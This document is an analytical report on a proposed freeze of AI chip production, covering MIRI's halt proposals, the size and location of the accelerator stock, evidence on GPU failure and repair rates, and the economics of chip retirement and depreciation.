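# Freezing AI chip production and letting existing chips wear out

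## What a production freeze with attrition means, and the chips it would act on

A production freeze with attrition is a way of limiting the computing power available for artificial intelligence (AI). A state, or more plausibly a group of states, stops production of new AI accelerators, the processors that do the heavy calculation in training and running AI models, but leaves existing ones in service. Over the following years, those chips break down or go out of use, a loss called attrition. Because nothing replaces them, the world's AI computing capacity falls without anyone confiscating or destroying hardware.

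People who want to slow AI development focus on chips because chips are hard to copy. Software and research ideas spread easily across borders, but only a handful of firms can make modern accelerators, and a leading AI developer needs many thousands of these chips.

A freeze in the strict sense is a complete halt. A production cap is the milder variant: the parties agree on a limit above zero for each year's new capacity. The same bookkeeping covers both:

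stock next year = stock this year + new capacity − capacity lost

A freeze sets production to zero, so any loss shrinks the stock, whereas a cap shrinks the stock only if it is below the yearly loss. If, for illustration, 5% of a stock of 20 million units is lost each year, a cap of 1 million units a year holds the stock level and a cap of 2 million lets it grow. The real loss rate is disputed, and it determines how fast a freeze would shrink the stock and how low a cap would have to be to shrink it.

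### Who has proposed a halt

The closest thing to a developed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose researchers want governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists tools governments could use to stop or restrict AI work. Two of them apply directly to chip plants. Governments could shut down specific plants in a way that others can check, or inspect working plants to make sure they produce no more than an agreed number of chips. The paper also outlines a Chip Production Moratorium, a worldwide pause in making new AI computing hardware.

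They argue for a halt because the hardware that dangerous AI would need may not exist yet. In July 2025, they cited forecasts that AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. On those forecasts, a halt would prevent most of that capacity from being built. They also think a halt is easier to check than a limit on how people use chips, because rival states need only establish that no one is making new cutting-edge chips. They allow that one state might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort. They think controls on existing chips and on algorithmic research would help, but may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades.

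That last claim is the weak point. If the existing chips are enough to build a dangerous system, perhaps with better algorithms, then halting production comes too late, and somebody has to deal with those chips. Barnett and colleagues accept that the plan's effectiveness depends on how soon governments enact it. In their plan, the halt works by preventing growth, and they do not suggest that existing chips would wear out in time to help.

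A second MIRI proposal, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would instead let factories keep producing AI chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory into monitored sites, and monitor what all of them do. The coalition would ban any training run (the computation that produces a model) above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

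Attrition plays no part in that scheme either. The coalition controls chips by monitoring their location and use, so the failure of a monitored chip makes little difference. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, longer than today's chips are expected to survive. Those chips would wear out during a halt that long, but a coalition that permitted new production could replace them.

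In the wider public debate, advocates of a hardware moratorium even count the survival of existing chips as an advantage, because current services would keep running and the economic shock would be smaller. The hope that a freeze will also shrink the stock of chips is not part of the main proposals and needs its own evidence.

### Breakout time and detection time

Arms controllers judge a limit partly by what would happen if a party abandoned it. Breakout time is how long that party would need to reach the capability the agreement was meant to prevent. In nuclear diplomacy, it usually means the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Detection time is how long the other parties need to notice the violation. An agreement deters cheating when the other parties can detect a violation and respond in less than the breakout time.

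For AI there are two quite different ways to break out. One is to restart chip production, which takes a long time. Wafers alone need months to pass through an advanced plant, and a state that has let its plants decay, or never had any, faces years of work. The other is to take the chips that already exist and use them for a forbidden training run. The time for that run is roughly

time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved)

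Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that a developer gets half of a chip's rated speed. At that speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the treaty's ban at 10^24 operations (own arithmetic). This helps explain why they chose so low a number for unmonitored chips.

A run a thousand times larger, at 10^27 operations, would take a state that still had a million H100s about 12 days. If attrition had removed half of those chips, it would take about 23 days (own arithmetic, ignoring the considerable difficulty of making so many chips work together). Breakout time is inversely proportional to the number of chips left, but for a large holder it starts out very short. Algorithmic progress shortens it further, since it lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. A production freeze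 would therefore be much better at blocking breakout through new chips than through old ones, at least in its early years.

### What goes into an accelerator

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei are the largest designers of AI accelerators, and most of them own no chip factory. They send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers in plants known as fabs. Each finished wafer yields many processor dies. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, supplies the processor with data quickly. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's HBM. In the last major step, advanced packaging, TSMC joins the die and the memory into one accelerator. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes the die and memory stacks as lying side by side on a thin piece of silicon called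 an interposer. This packaging is called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

Most of the public numbers on AI chips come from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), nearly the entire world supply passes through TSMC, and the machines that print the finest circuits come from one Dutch company, ASML. The main exception is Huawei's Ascend chips, which made up about 6% of the chips sold in 2025. American export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it makes these chips through a separate manufacturing chain, which a worldwide freeze would also have to stop.

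A freeze would also have to specify which production step it stops. The logic fabs that make AI processor dies mostly serve other customers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Closing packaging and HBM lines would therefore affect almost only AI, while closing the logic fabs would also severely disrupt the supply of phones and ordinary computers.

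The narrower halt would still let a party make processor dies and store them for later packaging, a reserve known as a die bank. Chipmakers also hold half-built chips in the normal course of business. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had finished dies but no memory or packaging at the end of September 2025. A treaty that counted only finished accelerators would not cover these chips, and one that counted only new wafers would let their owners complete them.

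### Chips and H100-equivalents

Accelerators differ so much in computing power that simply counting chips is misleading, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

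Epoch AI's sales estimates for the first quarter of 2024 show how much the two measures can differ. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| Accelerator | Chips sold | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 550,503 | 550,503 | 1.00 |
| Google TPU v5e | 416,458 | 82,702 | 0.20 |
| Amazon Trainium1 and Inferentia | 250,000 | 48,000 | 0.19 |
| Nvidia H20 (a weaker model for China) | 139,117 | 20,807 | 0.15 |
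| Huawei Ascend 910B | 100,000 | 35,379 | 0.35 |
| AMD MI300X | 34,445 | 45,514 | 1.32 |

Including the smaller lines, the quarter's sales came to about 1.75 million chips, or 0.92 million H100e (own arithmetic). Google's TPU v5e made up nearly a quarter of the chips but only 9% of the capacity.

This matters for attrition because older chips tend to be less powerful. If the oldest hardware goes first, the number of chips in service falls faster than total capacity. Losing every Trainium1 and Inferentia chip in the table would remove 250,000 accelerators but no more capacity than losing 48,000 H100s. A party to a freeze could therefore report losing many chips while losing very little capacity.

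H100e, the standard unit, measures a chip's theoretical speed, but real performance also depends on things like memory and the links between chips. In the data insights on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Jason Li found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. This means H100e can understate how much more work newer chips do and overstate the capacity left when only older chips remain.

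### The size of the stock

*Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, January 2026) reported that global capacity had passed 15 million H100e, with a power demand of over 10 gigawatts. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, May 2026) put the total at roughly 20 million. The May figure counts everything sold up to the end of 2025, so the difference does not represent growth between January and May. The January figure probably covers sales up to around the end of September 2025, when the corresponding total was about 16 million.

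The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million accelerators by late 2025. This chip count matches the other total of 20 million by coincidence, because large numbers of weak chips happened to balance smaller numbers of strong ones.

Some chips that have been sold are not yet running, because buyers need time to install them. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. That leaves between 4 and 8 million H100e sold but not yet running. If a freeze stopped production overnight, the working stock would keep growing for some months as owners installed the chips they had already bought.

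Epoch AI's totals for the whole stock run only to the end of 2025, but its sales data show how fast additions have grown since. Epoch AI reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and now doubles every nine months. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Recent figures from Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, fit the fast trend. It shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e, or a tenth of all the capacity sold worldwide up to the end of 2025.

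About 4 million H100e were sold in the last quarter of 2025. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, about 10 million would be sold in the last quarter of 2026, and total sales would reach roughly 50 million by the end of that year. This is a rough projection (own arithmetic) that depends on steady growth. Delaying a freeze by just the last quarter of 2026 would then add half as much capacity as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. This is a serious matter for the Chip Production Moratorium, because Barnett and colleagues based their case on the idea that the necessary hardware might not exist yet, which becomes harder to believe with each quarter.

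Growth at this pace also makes the stock very young. Capacity tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year (own arithmetic). A freeze would therefore begin with most of the hardware near the start of its life.

All of these totals are cumulative sales, and Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips. It explains in its notes on the sales data that accelerators last several years, though how many is controversial, and that growth has been so fast that retirements can hardly affect the total. Everything listed for 2022 and 2023 adds up to about 1.6 million H100e, so even if all of those chips had been retired, they would account for only 8% of the total at the end of 2025 (own arithmetic). Under a freeze, however, retirements would become the main thing to know, and there is no comparable public series for them.

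Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for individual chips and quarters extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate. It is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium, and it leaves out the smaller chip designers.

### Who holds it

Using customs records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes for itself), and about 18% in other countries.

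China's share is much smaller when measured by ownership. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. This figure covers the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought through ordinary channels. It excludes chips smuggled past American export controls and computing power that Chinese firms rent from data centres abroad.

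Smuggling could account for most of the gap. In a report listed on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, Isabel Juniewicz estimated that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. China's share of just over 5% is about 1 million of the world's 20 million H100e. Adding the median raises that share to about 8%, and the full range gives about 6% to 13% (own arithmetic). The rest of the gap may arise because customs records and company purchases cover different things and the October figure covers a longer period.

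American companies probably own some capacity abroad as well. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone held 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. With other American owners such as Elon Musk's xAI included, the share probably exceeds the 72% located in the United States. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers can generally rent this overseas capacity under current export rules, subject to screening.

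A chip's location is usually a better guide than its ownership for judging a freeze. A government that abandons an agreement can commandeer the chips on its territory, whoever owns them, but its companies could lose access that same day to the capacity they rent overseas. The chips smuggled into China are available for breakout, but outsiders don't know their number to within a factor of five.

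## How AI chips fail and how far they can be repaired

Published figures for how many AI chips break in a year range from under 1% to about half, mostly because some include every fault that interrupts work and others include only chips that had to be replaced. Attrition through failure depends only on the chips that cannot be returned to service, a narrower count still.

### What breaks, and why

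The package that holds an accelerator's processor and memory sits on a circuit board with many small parts that supply its power. In a typical large server, eight of these boards plug into one baseboard. Fast links connect the boards, network cards connect the server to the rest of the cluster, and any of these parts can fail.

Memory causes the most trouble. Stray particles, heat and small defects can flip stored bits. Error-correcting codes can fix one flipped bit but not two in the same block of data. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a field report on a cluster of 504 GPUs, reproduces failure figures from ByteDance's production clusters, which have more than 10,000 GPUs. Memory errors made up 38.9% of failures there, and GPUs losing their connection to the host computer made up 2.0%.

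The processor itself wears out mainly through electromigration, in which current slowly pushes metal atoms along the chip's tiny wires until a gap opens. Engineers estimate its effect with Black's equation:

median life = A × j^(−n) × e^(E/kT)

Here j is the current density, T the absolute temperature, k Boltzmann's constant and E the energy an atom needs to move. A and n are constants that engineers fit to tests. With E at 0.9 electronvolts, a typical value for copper wiring, cooling a chip from 85°C to 75°C multiplies its life by about 2.3 (own arithmetic). An owner who expects no replacements can therefore make chips last longer by running them cooler and slower.

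Solder joints wear out more from changes in temperature than from heat itself. Silicon, package and board expand by different amounts, so each temperature change strains the joints between them. As a rule of thumb, the number of heating and cooling cycles that solder survives falls with the square of the temperature swing, so halving the swing gives about four times as many cycles. AI training produces many of these cycles. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a Meta paper, describes tens of thousands of GPUs raising or cutting their power draw at the same moment, for example while they wait for the system to save its progress.

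Power components can burn out, especially since a modern accelerator draws 700 watts or more. Connectors work loose, and cables and optical links fail. Minor parts can also ruin a board, as corroding resistors did to thousands of boards on the Titan supercomputer.

Researchers disagree about how much heat matters, partly because they study different faults. Oles, Schmedding and colleagues linked memory errors in supercomputer GPUs to high power use but found no significant link to higher temperatures. They also found that a GPU with one such error was prone to more, perhaps because of differences in manufacturing. On the Titan supercomputer, by contrast, GPUs far from the cold air failed sooner.

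### The bathtub curve

Reliability engineers expect the failure rate of chips to follow a bathtub-shaped curve. The rate starts high because chips with manufacturing defects fail in their first weeks or months. It then stays low for years, when failures are mostly random, and rises again as parts wear out.

Most of the chips in use when a freeze began would be early on the bathtub curve, because the stock is so young. Some defective chips would still fail in the first months. After that, with no new chips arriving, the failure rate should fall to its lowest level and rise again only when chips began to wear out. Nobody has shown when that happens for the H100, because the oldest ones have been in use for only about four years.

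### Stopped jobs and dead chips

In a large training run, thousands of GPUs work in lockstep, so one fault can stop them all. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure in under half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so with 100,000 links, one would fail about every 26 minutes (own arithmetic). But only about a fifth of those links would fail in a year, and a technician can replace a link without touching a GPU.

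Real links fail far less often than that. Alibaba found that 0.057% of them failed each month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), but a single large training job still crashed once or twice a month.

Many faults disappear after a restart. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) separates transient hardware errors, such as a flipped bit or a link that briefly drops out, from permanent ones, which need repair or replacement by a vendor. Only permanent faults can reduce the stock of working chips, and some of those can be repaired.

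### Where the 9% a year comes from

The most widely quoted failure rate for AI chips comes from 54 days of training Llama 3's largest model on 16,384 H100s. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in that time, 47 of them planned. It classed 148 of the other 419 as "Faulty GPU" and attributed 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory.

Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article for Tom's Hardware, turned these counts into an annual rate of about 9%. The calculation is easy to repeat:

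(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9.1%

Meta's table gives the 148 faults as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. If the percentage were right, the count would be 126 and the annual rate about 8%. The percentage is probably the error, because the listed causes add up to 419 only if the count is 148 (own arithmetic).

The larger problem is that the 220 events were interruptions to a job, so a GPU that failed, restarted and went back to work counts the same as one that never worked again. A single bad GPU could also be counted more than once. Engineers had to intervene significantly by hand only three times in the 54 days, and automation handled everything else. Some of the GPUs may still have died, since software can move a job to other machines and leave a dead chip to be dealt with later. The paper doesn't give the number of GPUs that Meta replaced, so it can't be used to calculate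 a rate of permanent failure.

The count also leaves out some failures, such as those of GPUs that were not in the run at the time. Still, 9% is better read as a rough upper limit for this cluster than as a central estimate.

AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (December 2025) left out the caveat and reported that Meta had found "an annual failure rate of 9 percent". Even if 9% of chips did fail each year, only about 25% would have failed after three years, and about half would still be working after seven (own arithmetic). Shilov got 27% after three years by multiplying by three, which overlooks that each year's losses come out of a smaller group.

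### Other large clusters

Interruption rates can be badly misleading, as data from two of Meta's research clusters show. Kokolis and colleagues followed the clusters for 11 months, covering 24,000 A100s (the Nvidia generation before the H100) and more than 150 million GPU-hours. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per thousand server-days and the smaller one 2.34. With eight GPUs per server, that is roughly 30 failures a year per hundred GPUs on the larger cluster and 11 on the smaller (own arithmetic).

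Those failures include broken network links, missing file systems and software bugs. On the larger cluster the rate swung between about 2.5 and 17.5 per thousand server-days within a year, in spikes that chip wear does not cause. A driver bug caused one surge until an update fixed it, and network links on a handful of servers caused a later one. Adding a new health check could also raise the recorded rate by exposing faults that had probably been there all along.

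Engineers in the study replaced failed or failing GPUs on the larger cluster at about three times the rate of the smaller one. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads may explain the difference. They don't publish the absolute number of swaps, which would have been the most useful figure for estimating attrition.

IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI systems, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). That would add up to 24–60% over a year. Many of these failures needed repair by the vendor, not just a restart. But the figure covers all kinds of hardware, and repaired machines return to service.

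### Delta: counting replacements

Delta, an academic supercomputer in Illinois, provides better evidence because its operators recorded both errors and replacements. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyses its logs for 448 A100s and 608 H100s. The H100s are part of Nvidia's GH200 module, which combines the GPU with a CPU.

| | A100 | H100 |
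|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Critical errors logged | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Uncorrectable memory errors | 34 | 24 |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Share replaced per year (own arithmetic) | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The operators replaced six GPUs after more than 16,000 critical errors. Most of the errors were invalid memory accesses, which can come from faulty user programs or driver bugs as well as bad hardware.

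The H100 column can be used to test the method behind the 9% directly. If every uncorrectable memory error had meant a lost chip, Delta would have lost H100s at 9.9% a year, close to the Llama 3 figure. But its operators replaced only one H100 for every twelve such errors (own arithmetic).

Two replacements are too few to give a precise rate. If failures occur at random, the 95% range is about 0.1% to 3% a year for the H100s and 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s (own arithmetic). Delta was also used less heavily than a commercial cluster, with its A100s busy 51% of the time on average and its H100s 41%. Because the H100s were new, the data don't measure wear-out.

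Newer chips may do worse because they have more memory. In the study, uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per H100 as per A100, mostly because each H100 on Delta has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 40 for the A100. The gap per gigabyte was much smaller. Accelerators released since then have even more memory. But hardware faults outside the memory almost vanished on the H100s, and Cui and colleagues attribute this to closer integration and better drivers.

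### Titan: a whole working life

The best public record of a large GPU fleet over its whole life comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 2012. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyses more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation, using methods from medical research on patient survival to estimate how many GPUs survive to a given age.

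As the Titan supercomputer entered its third year, its managers told The Next Platform that it was more stable than they had expected (*Lessons Learned on the World's Largest GPU Supercomputer*). But in 2016 its GPUs began to fail because silver sulfide was corroding a resistor on their boards, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of a study of the failures. GPUs that ran hotter or worked more failed more often.

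Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that the laboratory had replaced about 8,500 of the machine's GPUs, or 45%, by early 2017. Fewer than that had failed, because the laboratory replaced many GPUs before they broke down. It wanted to replace them all but could not, since Nvidia no longer made the part. It used Nvidia's analysis to pick the GPUs most likely to fail next.

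In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, software engineer Goedecke read approximate survival rates off the study's chart. In the best-cooled of the three cages in each cabinet, more than 95% of GPUs survived three years. Six-year survival in that cage ranged from over 90% in the coolest positions to just over 60% in the warmest, which means average yearly losses of under 2% and about 8% (own arithmetic). Goedecke did not check how the study corrected for early replacements.

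Titan's GPUs each drew far less power than an H100, so the percentages may not carry over. But Titan does show that a fleet can look healthy for years and then lose thousands of boards to a shared defect. The chips left under a freeze would face the same risk, because nearly all of them belong to a few designs made within a few years of one another.

### The claim of one to three years

Many articles about the AI boom say that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years. Shilov popularised the claim in an article based on a social media post by an investor who uses the name Tech Fund, who quoted an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google. The architect said that GPUs under the usual load of 60–70% would survive one or two years, three at most. Shilov wrote that he could not verify the architect's identity, but found the claim plausible given how much heat these chips produce.

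Goedecke traced the quotation further and concluded that it probably came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. The architect may well know a lot about AI without having seen the failure statistics for Google's hardware, and gave none.

The claim then gained authority as others repeated it. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Kshirsagar wrote that technical analyses had "converged" on a lifespan of one to three years. His only evidence for physical wear comes from the same architect. His other argument, that faster chips make older ones uneconomic, is stronger, but it concerns chips that still work. Two months later, AFP quoted him as an expert who thought two or three years was realistic.

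Delta's replacement record is enough to reject the claim as a statement about how long GPUs physically last. If half of all GPUs died within two years, Delta should have lost about 250 of its 448 A100s over the 895 days (own arithmetic). Its operators replaced four. Lighter use cannot plausibly explain a gap that large.

People who argue that AI chips last longer tend to cite company statements that are weaker evidence than they sound. Goedecke reports that, according to Google, some of its eight-year-old TPUs still run at full load. This shows that an AI chip can last eight years, but not how many of the original batch did. He also reports that the head of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. Technicians can replace the GPUs in a server and keep it in service, so a fair number of the chips could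 still have died. Amazon also benefits if investors believe that its hardware lasts. Still, the claim would be hard to sustain if A100s commonly died within three years, and customers can still easily rent A100s.

In November 2025, Nvidia defended a chip life of four to six years, citing real-world evidence and usage trends. That figure reflects both how long chips physically survive and how long they are worth running. Most chips appear to physically survive longer than this range suggests.

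### What owners can repair

A100 and H100 GPUs can repair some memory faults themselves. When one finds a bad row of memory, it can substitute a spare at the next reset, up to 512 times per GPU. On Delta's H100s, substitution worked 59% of the time, and in most of the remaining cases the GPU isolated the damaged area and kept running. Together these methods dealt with 92% of uncorrectable memory errors. Cui and colleagues recorded eight failed substitutions on the H100s, which they attribute to a shortage of spare rows.

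Other faults need a restart of the server. One such recovery on Delta took 23 hours, leaving the server's healthy GPUs idle. Operators therefore keep spare capacity. Cui and colleagues calculated that a large job would need 5% more hardware than it uses to stay available 99.9% of the time. Software can shorten the interruptions. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that a system for clusters of about 2,000 accelerators raised the share of hardware failures it resolved automatically from 43% to 98% in five months. Repairs themselves still had to wait for the vendor's servicing schedule.

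When a board fails for good, its owner usually replaces it. Under a freeze, replacements would have to come from spares or other servers, so owners would benefit from combining working boards from damaged servers. If 3% of GPUs died at random in a year, about 22% of eight-GPU servers would have at least one dead GPU. An owner who discarded those servers would lose about 22% of capacity, while one who moved working boards between servers would lose about 3% (own arithmetic). A freeze on AI chips would not need to close the manufacturers of most other server parts that fail, such as power supplies, disks and ordinary processors.

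Some failed boards can be repaired too. A technician can replace a burnt power component or a corroded resistor with a part from the open market or from another failed board. A failed memory stack is much harder to replace, because it connects to the layer beneath through thousands of microscopic joints inside a sealed package. An owner without a packaging plant will generally have to keep the accelerator only for parts.

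Independent firms in China already repair Nvidia's AI chips. Because of American export controls, owners of smuggled or older H100s and A100s there cannot count on Nvidia to service them. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms specialised in these repairs, and one in Shenzhen said it handled up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month. These are the firms' own claims, and there is no public record of how many repairs succeed or how long they last. Even so, the trade shows that repair can continue without the manufacturer, at least while donor boards and ordinary components remain available. A freeze would give owners everywhere the same incentive to repair their chips, and a treaty would have to state whether rebuilding a dead accelerator counts as making a new one.

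### A range for permanent loss

For chips in their first five or six years, with decent cooling and access to repairs, a permanent loss of 1–5% a year is a defensible estimate, with 2–3% most likely. This is a judgement from thin data. Delta's six replacements work out at about 0.5% a year across both types of GPU, but its chips were young or lightly used. Commercial fleets are used more heavily, and Meta's experience suggests that a heavier workload can triple the number of GPUs that need swapping. The best-cooled positions on Titan lost under 2% a year, and the warmer ones in the same cage lost considerably more.

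A loss of 9% is a reasonable stress case for hot, heavily used chips without good access to parts. Beyond about six years there is too little evidence to give a range, and a defect like Titan's could push losses well above 9% for a year or two. Replacement counts can also overstate losses, since a vendor may refurbish a GPU that an operator has sent back.

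## Why working chips are retired, and how a freeze would change that

A permanent failure rate of 1–5% a year does not easily explain why a chip's useful life is put at four to six years. At 3% a year, about 86% of chips would still work after five years (own arithmetic). The useful-life figure is shorter mainly because owners expect to stop using chips that still work, on the assumption that better chips will keep arriving.

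### Three meanings of "useful life"

A chip's accounting life is the number of years over which its owner spreads the purchase cost, a practice called depreciation. A company that buys $1 billion of servers reports an expense of $167 million a year if it assumes six years of use, and $200 million if it assumes five.

Most of the periods below come from *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026), which uses the companies' latest annual reports. Those reports group AI chips with other servers. The figures for Lambda and Nebius, two smaller firms that rent out GPUs, come from SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). The source for Microsoft's latest change is Hudson Labs, which analyses company filings.

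| Company | Accounting life of servers, in years | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6, but 5 for some | Cut some from 6 to 5 in January 2025 |
| Alphabet (Google) | Generally 6 | None stated |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 | Raised from 4 to 6 in fiscal 2023 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 | Raised most to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| CoreWeave (rents out GPUs) | 6 | Raised from 5 to 6 in January 2023 |
| Lambda | 5 | – |
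| Nebius | 4 | – |

Apart from Microsoft's lower bound, these depreciation periods run from four to six years, the same range Nvidia gave when it defended the life of its chips. They derive largely from the periods used for ordinary servers. Amazon depreciated its servers over three years until January 2020, when it moved to four because they were staying useful for longer. Google and Microsoft then lengthened their periods too, and all three companies used six years from January 2024, when Amazon moved up from five. SiliconANGLE points out that they settled on six years before they began spending heavily on AI chips.

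Companies' estimates of how long their servers will last also depend heavily on judgement. Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers on the same day that Meta lengthened its estimate for most of its own. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute its change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and put the extra depreciation in 2025 at $1.4 billion. Meta (2025) expected its change to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

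A chip can keep working after its accounting life ends. The owner then has none of its cost left to report as an expense, so an old server that still earns money looks more profitable than before.

A chip design is also used to train frontier AI models for a few years. Epoch AI measures this period from the design's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. It counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. The median was 3.9 years for the five designs from Nvidia's V100 (2017) onward, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years, and 2.6 years for seven older designs.

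Five designs are a small sample. Developers publish models weeks or months after training them, which makes the estimated lives slightly too long. Epoch AI also leaves out any design that a frontier developer had used in the previous seven months. Some of those may turn out to last longest, so leaving them out could make the estimates too short.

A chip's frontier life ends when the largest developers move to bigger clusters of newer chips, even if the chip still works and is profitable. In a freeze, developers would have no newer chips to move to, so the last generation made would stay at the frontier indefinitely.

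An owner retires a working chip at the end of its economic life. That life lasts as long as the owner is better off running the chip than switching it off or replacing it.

### When an owner switches a chip off

An owner making this decision can ignore what the chip cost, because switching it off does not bring the money back. The chip is worth running as long as

rent per hour × share of hours rented > power + space + upkeep

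Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, but with its share of the server and the cooling it draws about 1.4 kilowatts. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $0.11 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 for actual deals in mid-October and a median advertised rate of $3.53. Electricity therefore came to about 4% of the price in actual deals (own arithmetic).

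Even if the owner could rent the chip out only half the time, it would bring in about 12 times what its electricity cost. If space, staff and repairs cost four times as much as the electricity, the total including electricity would be $0.56 an hour. The hourly rent would have to fall by about 80% before the owner gained by switching the chip off. Electricity alone would use up the whole rent only if it cost almost $2 per kilowatt-hour (own arithmetic).

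Companies that use their chips only for their own products, such as Meta, earn no rent to compare with the running cost. They can instead compare that cost with what they would pay to rent the same capacity, which gives much the same answer.

A newer chip can push out one that still makes money if the owner has no spare power. The owner then wants the most income from each kilowatt, and gains from replacement when

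(new rent − purchase cost per hour) ÷ new power > old rent ÷ old power

Rents from September 2026 give an idea of how strong this pressure is. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported prices from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power. An H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, and a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, for $6.75. The B200 is rated at about 1,000 watts, so it would draw 2 kilowatts with the same proportion of overheads. The H100 therefore rented for about $2.34 an hour per kilowatt, and the B200 for about $3.38.

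If a B200 costs $40,000 and runs continuously for five years, its purchase price comes to about $0.91 an hour. Subtracting that leaves $2.92 per kilowatt. An owner short of power would therefore earn about 25% more by replacing H100s, before paying interest and refitting the building (own arithmetic). This incentive is modest, and the replaced H100s need not go out of service, because at those rents anyone with spare power would profit from buying and running them.

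### The dispute over depreciation

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 American housing collapse, accused the big technology companies of inflating profits by depreciating chips too slowly. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, as Ma reported in *What happens to old AI chips?* (2025). Kshirsagar had made a similar charge a month earlier. He calculated that if half of Microsoft's roughly $80 billion a year of AI spending went on hardware that lasted three years, the true cost would be about $13 billion a year, compared with $6.5 billion a year if it lasted six.

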